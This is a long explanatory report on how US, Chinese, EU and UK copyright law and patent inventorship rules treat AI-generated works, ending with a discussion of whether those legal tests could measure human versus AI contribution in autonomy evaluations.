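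Selection and arrangement usually need to involve more than two or three elements to qualify for copyright. Even when they qualify, other people may copy any single AI-generated element on its own. Modifying AI-generated material likewise gives a person no rights in the underlying material. The Office mentions a Midjourney tool that lets someone mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part, for example to replace a path through a meadow with a stream. Unlike prompts alone, such tools can let the person control where individual elements go.

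### Why prompts were not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's main argument is that a prompt conveys an idea and the AI system supplies the expression. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect a poem that fits the description, but the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure come from the system.

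Longer prompts also leave details unspecified. For the 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt added more than a dozen terms for the weather, lighting and camera. Gemini included the glasses and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" the prompt asked for. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand that holds the newspaper in the picture.

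When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture. Its brief describes a similar case, in which the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" led to twelve pictures with different shapes, eyes and shades of green. If one prompt can produce all of these, its words can't have determined which one appeared. The Office considers the person's control even weaker when a system rewrites the prompt before using it, as in the DALL-E 3 experiment.

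Revising the prompt many times doesn't change the Office's conclusion. After *Feist*, the hours a person spends are irrelevant, and the Office compares each new attempt to "re-rolling" the dice. It also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that people become authors of an output by accepting it. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued in his comments to the Office that a person who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset doesn't become a painter by finding one.

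The Copyright Office takes a narrower view of selection than an evaluator would. Picking the one correct proof out of 50 can raise the success rate by 62 percentage points, but under the Office's approach it would not make the person an author of the proof's text.

The Copyright Office limits its conclusion to "current generally available technology", meaning the systems of January 2025. It accepts that prompts might one day control the output so closely that the AI's part becomes rote or mechanical, as the printer's was in *Andrien*. It adds that people could instead end up with less control if systems rewrite prompts more.

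### Four AI cases

In 2018, Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and said it had made the picture autonomously. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. According to the Office's brief, the court pointed out that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow or widower, which makes sense only if authors are human. Artificial Inventor, the project behind Thaler's case, had argued that American law has long accepted corporations as authors, but people make the works that corporations own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

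The case settles very little about how much a person has to contribute. Thaler said that no human had contributed, and the appeals court declined to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The case also does not show that an AI made a picture without help, because the Copyright Office accepted Thaler's own description and did not investigate what he had done.

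Kashtanova also wrote the comic book **Zarya of the Dawn** and illustrated it with images from Midjourney. In February 2023 the Office decided that copyright covered the text, the choice of images, and their arrangement with the text on each page, but not the individual images. Someone could therefore reuse one picture from the book, but not reproduce its pages.

**A Single Piece of American Cheese.** Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, started this picture with one AI-generated image. He then made about 35 edits, each time marking a region, having the software fill it and choosing which result to keep. The Office refused registration at first, but granted it in January 2025 after Invoke supplied a time-lapse recording of the process. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated pieces. This went further than *Zarya*, because the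 arrangement was within a single picture made entirely of AI-generated pieces.

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize in a Colorado art competition in 2022. By Allen's account, he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each entry produced four images, which would make about 2,500 in all. He picked one and had Midjourney generate four variations of it, then chose one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution.

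The Office found that the retouching added some creative authorship, and offered to register Allen's own contributions if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image from his claim. He declined, and after two requests for reconsideration failed, he sued in September 2024. The lawsuit is therefore about whether his prompts and choices made him the author of the Midjourney image.

Allen made far more attempts than Keirsey made edits, but each time Keirsey accepted a fill, he settled one part of the picture and kept the rest. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image, and that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last. That argument slightly understates Allen's influence, because the variations resembled an image he had picked, but he could not choose which parts of that image to keep.

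Nobody outside Allen's side can check how closely the picture followed his prompts, because he refused to show them to the Office. He said that doing so could be like "explaining a magic trick", and described them only in general terms, as covering things like subject, tone, colours, composition and period style. He didn't claim to have specified the number of people, the dresses or the position of the lights.

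Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Artificial Inventor lists Allen's last brief on 27 February 2026, and the case was still pending in May. Neither Artificial Inventor nor Law360's case tracker, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, lists a ruling.

Even a ruling may leave the main question open. The Office says that the case doesn't concern the image models released from early 2025 onwards, some of which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. It also argues that the judge should overturn its refusal only if it was arbitrary, unsupported by the evidence or contrary to law. Under that standard, the judge could uphold the refusal without deciding that it was the best answer. Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control Over the Expressive Elements* (2025) stresses that, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper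 Bright*, courts have the final say where the law is ambiguous. The Office responds that *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, not the application of a settled rule to one picture.

### Declaring the AI's part

Applicants must tell the U.S. Copyright Office about AI-generated material if the work contains more than a *de minimis*, or trivial, amount of it. The Office doesn't set this amount in words or pixels, but refers to its ordinary rule for borrowed material, which lets applicants leave out brief quotations and short phrases.

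The registration form has one field for what the person created and another for what the claim excludes. Someone registering a comic like *Zarya* would claim the text and the selection and arrangement of text and images, and exclude the "images generated by artificial intelligence". Applicants should not list an AI system or its maker as a co-author merely because they used the system. An applicant who registered a work without mentioning the AI is supposed to file a correction.

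If an applicant leaves out essential information, the Office can cancel the registration. In a lawsuit over copying, a court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth.

The system depends heavily on applicants' honesty. Allen's original application didn't mention AI, and the Office learned about Midjourney only because the picture had been in the national news. The declaration is also much less detailed than Aliabadi and colleagues' table of contributions. Applicants have to briefly identify the human and AI material, but don't have to include the prompts, the number of attempts or the discarded versions. An examiner can ask for these, as happened with Allen, but can't rerun the process.

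### Photographers and chance

Allen argues that artists have always benefited from luck and that copyright protects the results. Commenters on the 2025 report made the same point, citing Jackson Pollock, who could not control exactly where his paint landed, and wildlife photographers, who may leave a camera in place until an animal walks past.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that authorship depends on the "degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements. The wildlife photographer chose the location, angle and exposure. Similarly, a sports photographer who takes 600 pictures and publishes one has already decided where to stand and when to press the button for each of the 600.

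*Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings, is more helpful to Allen. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accidental line and own it. But the line would still have come from the engraver's hand. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom the Office cites, argue that if people could become authors by adopting works they took no part in making, they would in effect acquire rights in ideas.

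The U.S. Copyright Office adds in its brief that photographers don't own everything in their pictures. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), an appeals court found that a photographer's copyright did not cover the subjects' pose, their clothes or the things they carried. The Office also says that randomness is evidence of how much of the picture came from Midjourney, but does not prevent registration.

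This is a good reply to Allen's claim to the whole image, but it doesn't fully explain why he should get no copyright in the part Midjourney generated. If photographers own the elements they controlled, a person who described an unusual composition in detail could claim the same right to that composition. The Office would presumably answer that a composition described in words is still an idea. That answer is convincing for a prompt like "three women in Renaissance dress", but less so for one that fixes the position and posture of every figure. Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. Allen's case would be a poor test of this view because he has kept his instructions secret.

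Gans objects to the argument from identical prompts in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, pointing out that a user can change an AI's temperature setting so that it gives the same response every time. The Office's report also notes that Midjourney users can get nearly identical pictures from the same prompt by fixing the "seed", a number that starts the generation process. These settings make the result repeatable without giving the user more control over it. Variation between runs is only a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that the prompt leaves so many choices open. It would leave them open even if the system returned the same picture every time.

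### Where is the line?

In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, Sookman (2025) objects to the Office's "categorical rejection" of the possibility that prompting amounts to authorship. The Office isn't entirely consistent about this. In its summary of the 2025 report, it says that prompts "do not alone provide sufficient control", but in its conclusion it says only that they are "unlikely" to meet the requirements. The second wording fits better with the Office's promise to judge each work individually, and it would allow an exceptional prompt to qualify as authorship even with existing technology.

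The opposite complaint is that the rules are too vague. Privacy World notes that it is unclear how much control is "sufficient", and expects the answer to vary from one examiner to another. The Office first refused Keirsey's picture and then registered it, which supports this view. Applicants know that 35 choices about parts of a picture were enough in one case and that 624 prompts were not enough in another, but they don't know whether five edits would be enough.

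The line between assistance and authorship is hard to draw for similar reasons. The Office lists finding bugs in a program as an assistive task, but the same tool might then rewrite the faulty function, which adds new expression. Under the 2023 guidance, an artist who edits a picture in Photoshop remains its author, but a footnote says that edits made with Photoshop's AI features need separate analysis. In the Randy Travis recording, the AI supplied the sound of the voice, which many listeners would consider the most expressive part of a Travis song.

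Some commenters asked for legislation to settle such questions. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that a statute could not draw a much clearer line, because the answer depends on each work and how it was made, and that court decisions would provide more guidance. Applicants who can't tell where their work falls may state that it contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact them to work out what they can claim.

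## How do other countries and patent law draw the line?

Suppose a person describes a picture to an AI, revises the description a few times and keeps the best result. The US Copyright Office would refuse to register the picture, and a court in Munich would probably deny it protection too, but a court in Beijing might well protect it. In Britain the person might own the copyright even if they contributed nothing creative. These courts and officials mostly agree about how the software works, but they apply different tests.

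### China: choices that show in the picture

The leading Chinese ruling, the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), concerned a realistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. Li made it in February 2023 with the image model Stable Diffusion and posted it online. Liu then used it without permission to illustrate a poem.

Li showed the court every step. Li had installed two add-on models that other people had shared, and typed about 25 terms describing what the picture should contain, such as "Japan idol" and "golden hour". Li also entered more than 100 terms for things to keep out of the picture, but had written only the first eight and copied the rest from a forum. After seeing the first image, Li made three changes one at a time: adjusting the weight of one model, lowering the seed by one, and adding nine terms, including "shy", "cool pose" and "best quality". The last change produced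 the fourth image, which Liu used.

The court accepted that Stable Diffusion had "drawn" the lines and colours, but still held that Li was the author, because Li had designed how the woman would appear, chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and picked the image that matched the plan. It added that the more a user's request differs from other people's, and the more specifically it describes the elements and layout, the more the picture reflects the user's personal expression.

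Unlike the US Copyright Office, the Beijing judges rejected the comparison between writing prompts and commissioning an artist. They reasoned that a commissioned artist has a will and adds their own judgements, but a model has no free will and is not a legal person, so the only intellectual input is the user's. They also ruled out the model's designer as the author, because the designer made the tool but did not work on this picture.

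This argument rules out other authors, but it doesn't show that Li determined enough of the picture to be its author. The US Copyright Office also believes that an AI can't be an author, and it concludes that some pictures have no author.

The court's evidence of originality has a similar weakness. At the trial, Li changed individual prompts and parameters and got different pictures. The court inferred that other users would enter different inputs and get different pictures, so this picture was personal to Li. But changing the seed by one, from 2692150199 to 2692150200, can also change the picture, and nobody makes that choice for artistic reasons. The demonstration proved that the picture depended on Li's inputs, but not that Li could control how it turned out.

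### Later Chinese cases

A court in Changshu became the second in China to protect an AI-generated image, and SCL describes its reasoning as similar to the first court's. But in March 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection in a dispute over pictures of butterfly chairs. According to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*, the court reasoned that images generated solely by entering prompts don't qualify because copyright requires an individual creative contribution. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (2025) argues that the rulings are compatible, since the earlier courts never promised to protect every AI image, but says Chinese courts may be moving towards American practice.

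The Beijing Internet Court later rejected a creator named Zhou's claim to copyright in a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had no records from the time and tried to recreate the process during the lawsuit. The court found that Zhou had used a function in the AI software that writes a description of a finished picture, so the resulting words couldn't show what Zhou had originally typed. An appeals court upheld the decision, which the Beijing court announced in September 2025.

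Li's evidence had also included a reconstruction recorded on video, but Li still had the prompts, settings and seed, which reproduced the disputed image. A description that software writes afterwards is much weaker evidence, because software can describe any picture, including one made without AI.

The court therefore decided Zhou's case on proof and left open whether the original prompts would have been enough. Linklaters' *China documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* reports the court's view that generating images with AI takes less direct human input than using a brush or a camera, but that this doesn't rule out protection. Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, and records of what they selected and changed.

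In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered a claim to the prompts themselves. 정 (2026) explains in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가* that an art company had written six Midjourney prompts combining Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and details such as mirror symmetry. The defendants entered the same prompts, got very similar pictures and published them. The company sued over the copying of its text and lost. The court held that the prompts listed conventional elements without any structure that showed an author's personality, and that they conveyed ideas rather than expression. It said that a prompt with a narrative structure or distinctive language might qualify for protection.

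This ruling fits awkwardly with the one in Li's favor, because Li's prompts were also lists of elements. If such a list contains only ideas, it is hard to see how typing it makes the resulting picture the user's expression. The expression may come from the later rounds, when the user reacts to the pictures. If so, a single unrevised prompt should not give the user copyright, as the Zhangjiagang court held.

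Courts have continued to protect larger AI-assisted projects. 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (September 2026) reported that a court in Wuhan had held a company liable for copying a 47-episode drama one day after its release, retitling it and adding advertisements. A drama of that length gives its makers many more choices than a single picture does, so the case is a poor guide to how much copyright protection prompts alone can receive.

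China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but chose not to decide yet how to assign authorship because opinions differed too widely, according to 孟 (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*. The guidance does cover liability for AI output that infringes somebody else's copyright. Each party's liability is to match its ability to control the output and its duty of care. Courts are to consider, among other things, what each party did during generation and who supplied the training data.

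### The European Union: free and creative choices

EU copyright protects an "author's own intellectual creation". The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to newspaper articles in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a media-monitoring company that reproduced extracts of eleven words. Copyright doesn't protect single words, but the court held that an eleven-word extract might qualify because writers express their creativity through the choice, order and combination of words.

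In *Painer* (2011), newspapers had published portraits of a child without permission from the freelance photographer who took them. The court explained that authors make a work their own through "free and creative choices", which give it a "personal touch". A portrait photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle while shooting, and the developing technique or software afterwards. Similar choices made Napoleon Sarony the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Choices that technical rules dictate don't count, because they are not free.

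Neither case established how many of the choices a person has to make when a machine makes the rest. The Munich Local Court had to decide this in February 2026, in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (AG München, 2026). The claimant had made three logos with a generative AI, and an acquaintance copied them onto another website. The two had already argued about whether copyright can protect AI output. The court suspected they were litigating partly out of academic interest, but ruled anyway.

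It held that a prompt can make someone an author only if its creative elements dominate the output, so that the whole can count as that person's own original creation. None of the logos met this standard:

- For a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, the claimant had written two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo. The court found no creative decision in them.
- For an envelope in front of a building with columns, the claimant had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Most of it was too general to indicate what the logo would look like, such as the request for a "modern, minimal, and distinctly original" design. It specified a navy blue, but let the AI add other colours "if you deem them a good fit".
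- For a handshake with a ringing bell, the claimant had picked one of four suggestions and then asked for a series of changes. The court treated corrections of obvious errors, such as fingers of the wrong colour, as craftsmanship. Requests like "make the bell look more artistic" left the artistic decision to the AI.

The claimant compared this repeated revision to sculpting a block of stone. The court replied that time, diligence and a paid subscription are irrelevant, and that picking one of several suggestions isn't enough by itself.

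The handshake logo was the closest case. The claimant had asked for darker skin on the hand in the suit sleeve and lighter skin on the other, to represent diversity, and this human decision was visible in the logo. The court called some of these instructions detailed but held that they only slightly influenced features the AI had already shaped.

Li worked in a similar way, writing a prompt, making a few revisions and choosing a result. The Beijing court would probably have counted the decision about the hands, since it required only that a person's choices show in the result. In Munich, those choices have to dominate the result. Li would probably have lost there, because "cool pose" leaves the pose to the AI and "best quality" doesn't describe a particular picture.

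Under the Munich ruling, a person could still become an author through successive prompts if their influence on the output is clear and identifiable. The ruling comes from a local court, so other courts in Germany and the rest of the EU are free to disagree.

### The United Kingdom: whoever made the arrangements

British law has a special rule for literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is taken to be whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and the protection lasts 50 years. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that with a general-purpose AI, this will usually be the person who entered the prompt. On that view, writing a one-line prompt could be enough to make someone the author.

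The rule was meant to encourage investment in AI and in things like weather maps and statistical data, which were expensive to produce in the 1980s. It therefore doesn't require the person who made the arrangements to have been creative. That person need not be the user either. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a judge decided that the designer of a pool video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. A player controls each shot but doesn't design what it looks like. Someone who prompts a general-purpose model at least decides what the picture is about, which may be why the government expects the law to treat that person differently from the player.

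The section also seems to contradict itself. It covers only original works, and British courts now define originality much as the EU does, as the expression of an author's creative choices. A work with no human author can hardly express such choices. The UK Government thinks a court would still give the section some effect, since Parliament clearly intended it to have one, but acknowledges that nobody knows how such a work would qualify as original. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, which are also largely untested.

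In its report of 18 March 2026, the government proposed repealing section 9(3) but did not change the law. In its online survey, 78% of respondents opposed keeping the protection, and few people or companies appeared to use it. The government said it would keep monitoring the rule and remove it "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value". Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright* notes that the government gave no timetable, and Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but deferred.

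Repeal wouldn't affect works that people create with AI assistance, which have ordinary copyright. It would also leave in place the separate right that producers hold in sound recordings and films, which requires no creativity. British law protects a recording of birdsong this way, and would still protect a recording of an AI-generated song.

### Patent law: who had the idea?

Patent offices look for a person's ideas, which copyright offices disregard. In the United States, the inventor is the person responsible for *conception*, which the courts define as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

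Suppose an engineer asks an AI to design a quieter fan, and the AI proposes cutting notches of a certain depth into the blades. The engineer had a goal but no particular solution, so had not conceived the invention when writing the prompt. If the engineer had specified the notches and asked the AI only for drawings, the engineer would be the inventor. The US Copyright Office would still treat that instruction as an idea, so the engineer would have no copyright in the drawings.

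The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has changed its approach to such cases. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that guidance from February 2024 relied on the *Pannu* factors, a test courts had developed for joint inventors. Under this test, each person must contribute significantly to the conception or to making the invention work, contribute something "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known.

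The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) withdrew that approach. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2022, in another of Stephen Thaler's cases, that only people can be inventors. The USPTO reasoned that a person working with an AI therefore has no joint inventor to be compared with. It now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and uses the *Pannu* factors only to compare people with one another. A person who worked alone with an AI must meet the ordinary test of conception.

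In principle, this may be harder for that person, because a sole inventor has to have conceived the complete invention, while a significant contribution could satisfy the *Pannu* factors. In practice, the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so an examiner may never find out that the AI proposed the notches.

The USPTO's guidance also leaves open whether understanding a finished solution counts as conceiving it. Once the engineer has read the AI's proposal, the engineer has a definite and complete idea of the fan. The USPTO says that inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others" and that an AI may generate ideas. If understanding the solution counts as conceiving it, almost anyone who reads an AI's invention carefully could claim to have invented it. The rule for new plant varieties suggests that understanding alone shouldn't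 count. A plant's inventor must have contributed to creating the plant as well as recognising that it was unique, and the USPTO also applies this rule to plants that people develop with AI.

China's Supreme People's Court was more decisive about patents than about copyright. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that, under the court's September guidance, a person who uses AI is the inventor if they contributed creatively to the invention's substantive features. 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, adds that an invention can't be patented if no person contributed substantially to it. The court's test for inventorship differs from the American one because a person could contribute creatively to a substantive feature without having conceived the whole invention.

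### The tests side by side

The last column of the table applies to a person who writes a brief prompt and uses the AI's first answer unchanged. For the patent test, the prompt states a problem and the AI finds the solution.

| Test | What counts | Evidence | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Human control over the expression | The applicant's account of the human and AI parts, plus prompts or drafts if the examiner asks | Nobody |
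| Chinese copyright, following the Beijing Internet Court | Personal choices that show in the result | Original prompts, settings, and records of selection and changes | Possibly the user if the prompt is specific and unusual, otherwise probably nobody |
| EU copyright, as AG München applied it | Free and creative choices that dominate the result | The wording of the prompts, compared with the output | Nobody |
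| UK section 9(3) | Making the necessary arrangements | Who set up and started the process, though courts have given little guidance | Usually the user |
| US patent law | A definite idea of the complete invention | A detailed description of the idea, though the USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are correct | Nobody, unless understanding the AI's solution counts as conceiving it |

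## Do the copyright tests carry over to measuring autonomy?

The legal tests decide who owns a right, but an evaluator of autonomy wants to know how much of a result depended on people. No court or scholar has used these tests to grade an AI, and the closest scholarly work applies mathematics to copyright disputes. Turning the tests into rules for evaluators is therefore untried, and two invented cases help to show where it works.

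The *hint proof* reuses the earlier example of a 6,000-bit proof. A mathematician gives an AI a conjecture and one sentence suggesting a substitution. The AI proves the conjecture in 12 of 20 runs with that sentence and in none of 20 without it. The sentence accounts for 1% of the proof's information.

In the *retry proof*, a mathematician gives an AI a different conjecture, reads each attempt, and replies "try again" 600 times before accepting the 601st. Each attempt has about a 1 in 600 chance of being right, and the AI presents them all as correct.

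An evaluator could already judge these cases using graded hints and replays, and a good rule should reach the same conclusions. The hint proof needed a human idea, though the AI did everything else. In the retry proof, the AI found the whole argument but couldn't tell that it had. If somebody had stated the conjecture in Lean, software could have rejected the 600 failures, and the AI would have needed no mathematician.

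### Control

The US Copyright Office takes different outputs from the same prompt as a sign that the person had too little control. The equivalent rule for evaluators is to run the prompt many times and credit the person with the features that stay the same and the AI with those that vary.

The rule is closely related to the information share $\varphi$. Conditional self-information, $I(y\mid x)$, is the surprise that remains in one output once the model has the prompt. Its average over all the outputs the model might produce is the *conditional entropy*:

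$$H(Y\mid x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,I(y\mid x).$$

A prompt that always leads to the same picture has an entropy of zero, and one that leads to any of 1,024 equally likely pictures has an entropy of 10 bits. The Office saw the effect of high entropy when it reran its prompt and got a different cat, but it didn't measure the entropy. For a given total $I(y)$, more remaining surprise also means a lower $\varphi$.

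Low variation is harder to interpret. Someone who asks an AI 20 times for the 100th prime number may get 541 every time, because only one answer is right. The rule then wrongly credits the person with the AI's answer, as $\varphi$ does.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in software. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) explains the method for comparing two programs that an appeals court set out in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A court first removes anything that is an idea, comes from the public domain, or is required for efficiency or compatibility. It then compares only what is left.

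An evaluator can likewise remove what the task dictated. If $t$ is the statement of the task and $h$ is the hint, the information that the whole prompt accounts for splits into two parts:

$$I(y)-I(y\mid t,h)=\underbrace{I(y)-I(y\mid t)}_{\text{task}}+\underbrace{I(y\mid t)-I(y\mid t,h)}_{\text{hint}}.$$

If an AI always answers 541 after reading the question, its answer has no surprise left for a hint to remove, so the hint would get no credit. Suppose the conjecture's statement removes 1,500 of the hint proof's 6,000 bits and the hint removes another 60. The whole prompt then has an information share of 26%, and the hint has a share of 1%. Measuring the hint separately from the question corrects the false credit for the prime number, but it still gives the decisive idea only 1% of the credit.

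Comparing the approach across runs works better than comparing the wording. Suppose all 20 runs with the hint try the substitution and none of the runs without it do. The hint then determined the approach, even if no two of the proofs share a paragraph. If 18 of the 20 runs without the hint had tried the substitution anyway, the AI would have been following its own habits, or there may have been no other way to prove the conjecture. So a person controlled a feature only if it stays the same across runs with their instruction and changes in runs without it.

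By this rule, the mathematician controlled the approach in the hint proof and nothing in the retry proof, because "try again" doesn't steer the AI towards any particular argument. That is right about the content, and it matches the Office's view that repeated prompting is like re-rolling dice. But the mathematician gets no credit under this rule for noticing which of the 601 attempts was correct.

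High variation doesn't prove autonomy either. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, point out that an image generator's output may be unpredictable, but its action is entirely predictable because it always makes an image. A research agent's actions are less predictable, since it might use different sources from the ones its user specified. An evaluator who counted only the differences between runs would rate a generator of random letters as highly autonomous.

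*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) goes further and argues that the probabilistic nature of AI output makes it philosophically unsuited to copyright. This argument can't help an evaluator, because it applies equally to a one-line prompt and to a prompt containing most of a proof. Guan (2026), in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, objects, by contrast, that asking who had "ultimate creative control" leaves out too many human contributions, and finds no workable framework for the common cases in which people guide, edit or curate what an AI generates.

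### With and without access

Scheffler and colleagues propose a copyright test that resembles an ablation. They want to measure how much a work $y$ owes to an earlier work $x$. The side alleging copying submits a computer program that produces $y$ with access to $x$, and the accused side submits one that produces $y$ without access to the protected parts of $x$. The cost of a program $M$ that runs for $t$ steps is

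$$C=|M|+\lceil\log_2 t\rceil,$$

where $|M|$ is its length in bits and the brackets mean rounding up. The measure is the difference between the two programs' costs. If access to $x$ made $y$ much easier to produce, the difference is large.

An evaluator could apply the test with the hint in place of the earlier work. Suppose, as before, that the hint raises the AI's chance of success from one in a million to 60%. If the same program generates and checks the attempts in both cases, its length cancels out. The running time falls by a factor of about 600,000, so the hint is worth about 19 bits. These bits measure the search that the hint saved, which reflects the hint's value much better than its 1% share of the text does. The 601 attempts at the retry proof amount to about 9 bits of search. Counting them as computation is fair if software can check the attempts, but not if a mathematician has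 to check them.

A court would count the hint as zero because it must filter out ideas before making the comparison. The evaluator needs the reverse of the *Altai* filter, one that removes wording, notation and routine steps and keeps the ideas. The adaptation is also loose because the framework doesn't yet cover programs that make random choices, as AI models usually do.

Scheffler and colleagues considered measures like $\varphi$ but rejected them because they require a "counterfactual probability distribution" that has little to do with copyright law. Xie and colleagues implicitly disagree, since they suggest that authors could establish originality by submitting their documented prompts along with the model's probabilities. Scheffler's objection is weaker for AI-written text, because the model does assign a probability to each text it might write in response to a prompt. It still partly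 applies to $I(y)$, which depends on how likely the model would be to write the text with no prompt.

*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) also calls current proposals for applying technical procedures to copyright misguided, and proposes measuring how generic a work is instead. Evaluators could treat hints similarly, giving people less credit for a suggestion that most AIs come up with by themselves than for one they never think of.

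### Recognisable material, selection and changes

The other ways to get an American copyright in AI-assisted work are easy to apply to the two proofs, but they give the people almost no credit.

| Test | Rule for an evaluator | Hint proof | Retry proof | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible human material | Credit the person with any of their own work that is still recognisable | One line at most | Nothing | How much of the proof depends on that line |
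| Selection and arrangement | Credit a creative choice and ordering of several elements | Nothing | Nothing, because the person kept one attempt | The skill needed to recognise a correct proof |
| Modification | Credit creative changes to the output | Nothing | Nothing | Small corrections that rescue a wrong proof |

Looking for recognisable material can also give people too much credit. If the mathematician had pasted in three pages of standard definitions and the AI had repeated them, three pages of the proof would count as human work, even if the AI could have supplied them itself. People can also disagree about what is recognisable. According to a 2025 commentary published by Mondaq, parts of the photograph do seem visible in the *Starry Night* picture that the Copyright Office refused to register.

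Selection affects the retry proof much more than it appears to in the table. The Kernochan Center, a group of copyright scholars whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, argued that the "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". That may be true, but having 601 attempts to select from, instead of one, raised the chance of getting at least one correct proof from 0.17% to 63%.

Neither mathematician edited the AI's work. If one of them had corrected a sign, the change would have been too small to qualify for copyright, even though it might have fixed the proof. A new introduction could have qualified without changing the mathematics.

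Japan's official guidelines, which the Office summarises, combine several of these tests. They consider the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the person's selection among outputs, and any later human changes. An evaluator would want to record all four. But the summary gives no weights, and the number of attempts could count in either direction. The 601 attempts at the retry proof show both the mathematician's persistence and the AI's unreliability.

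### Joint authors and necessary arrangements

Joint authorship seems a natural model for a person working with an AI, if the evaluator ignores the rule that an AI can't be an author. In the Copyright Office's view, an AI can't intend to share authorship, so the evaluator is left with the tests of expression and control.

The person who supplied the hint isn't a joint author, because the hint was an idea and a joint author must contribute expression. If the evaluator drops that requirement, the person and the AI become joint authors with equal shares, which is the same split the Shapley value gives.

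"Control" can mean authority over a work or determining its details, and the two meanings give opposite answers for the retry proof. Spike Lee controlled *Malcolm X* partly because he could reject anything his consultant suggested. The mathematician had the same power over the AI and used it 600 times. But under the Copyright Office's approach to prompts, the mathematician controlled nothing, because rejecting one attempt doesn't determine what the next will contain. Evaluators need to record the two kinds of control separately, since an AI can work out every detail while a person keeps the power to stop it.

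According to Mondaq's commentary, the appeals court in the dispute over James Earl Reid's sculpture was more open to joint authorship than the Office's summary suggests. The court noted that the charity had conceived the idea "in starkly specific detail" and directed Reid enough to get what it wanted. The parties settled before any court decided whether this made the charity a joint author. On this reasoning, someone who gave an AI a long series of specific hints might be a joint author of the resulting proof, but someone who only asked it 600 times to try again would not.

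The British test gives the credit to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for the work. The operator chose the conjecture, paid for the AI and started it, so they get all the credit for both proofs. They would get just as much if the AI, given only the conjecture's statement, had proved it at the first attempt. OpenAI's staff would get the credit for everything its 10,000 agents discovered about the Navier–Stokes equations.

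A test that gives the same answer whatever help the AI had can't show that one AI is more autonomous than another. The answer would change only if an AI began work that nobody had arranged, for example by renting its own computers and choosing its own project. People who evaluate dangerous autonomy care about this extreme case, but the test can't distinguish between lower levels of autonomy.

### Does patent conception fit better?

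Patent law credits ideas, so it avoids the main problem with the copyright tests. Applying the same rule, an evaluator would credit whoever first had a definite idea of the complete solution, clear enough to leave only routine work.

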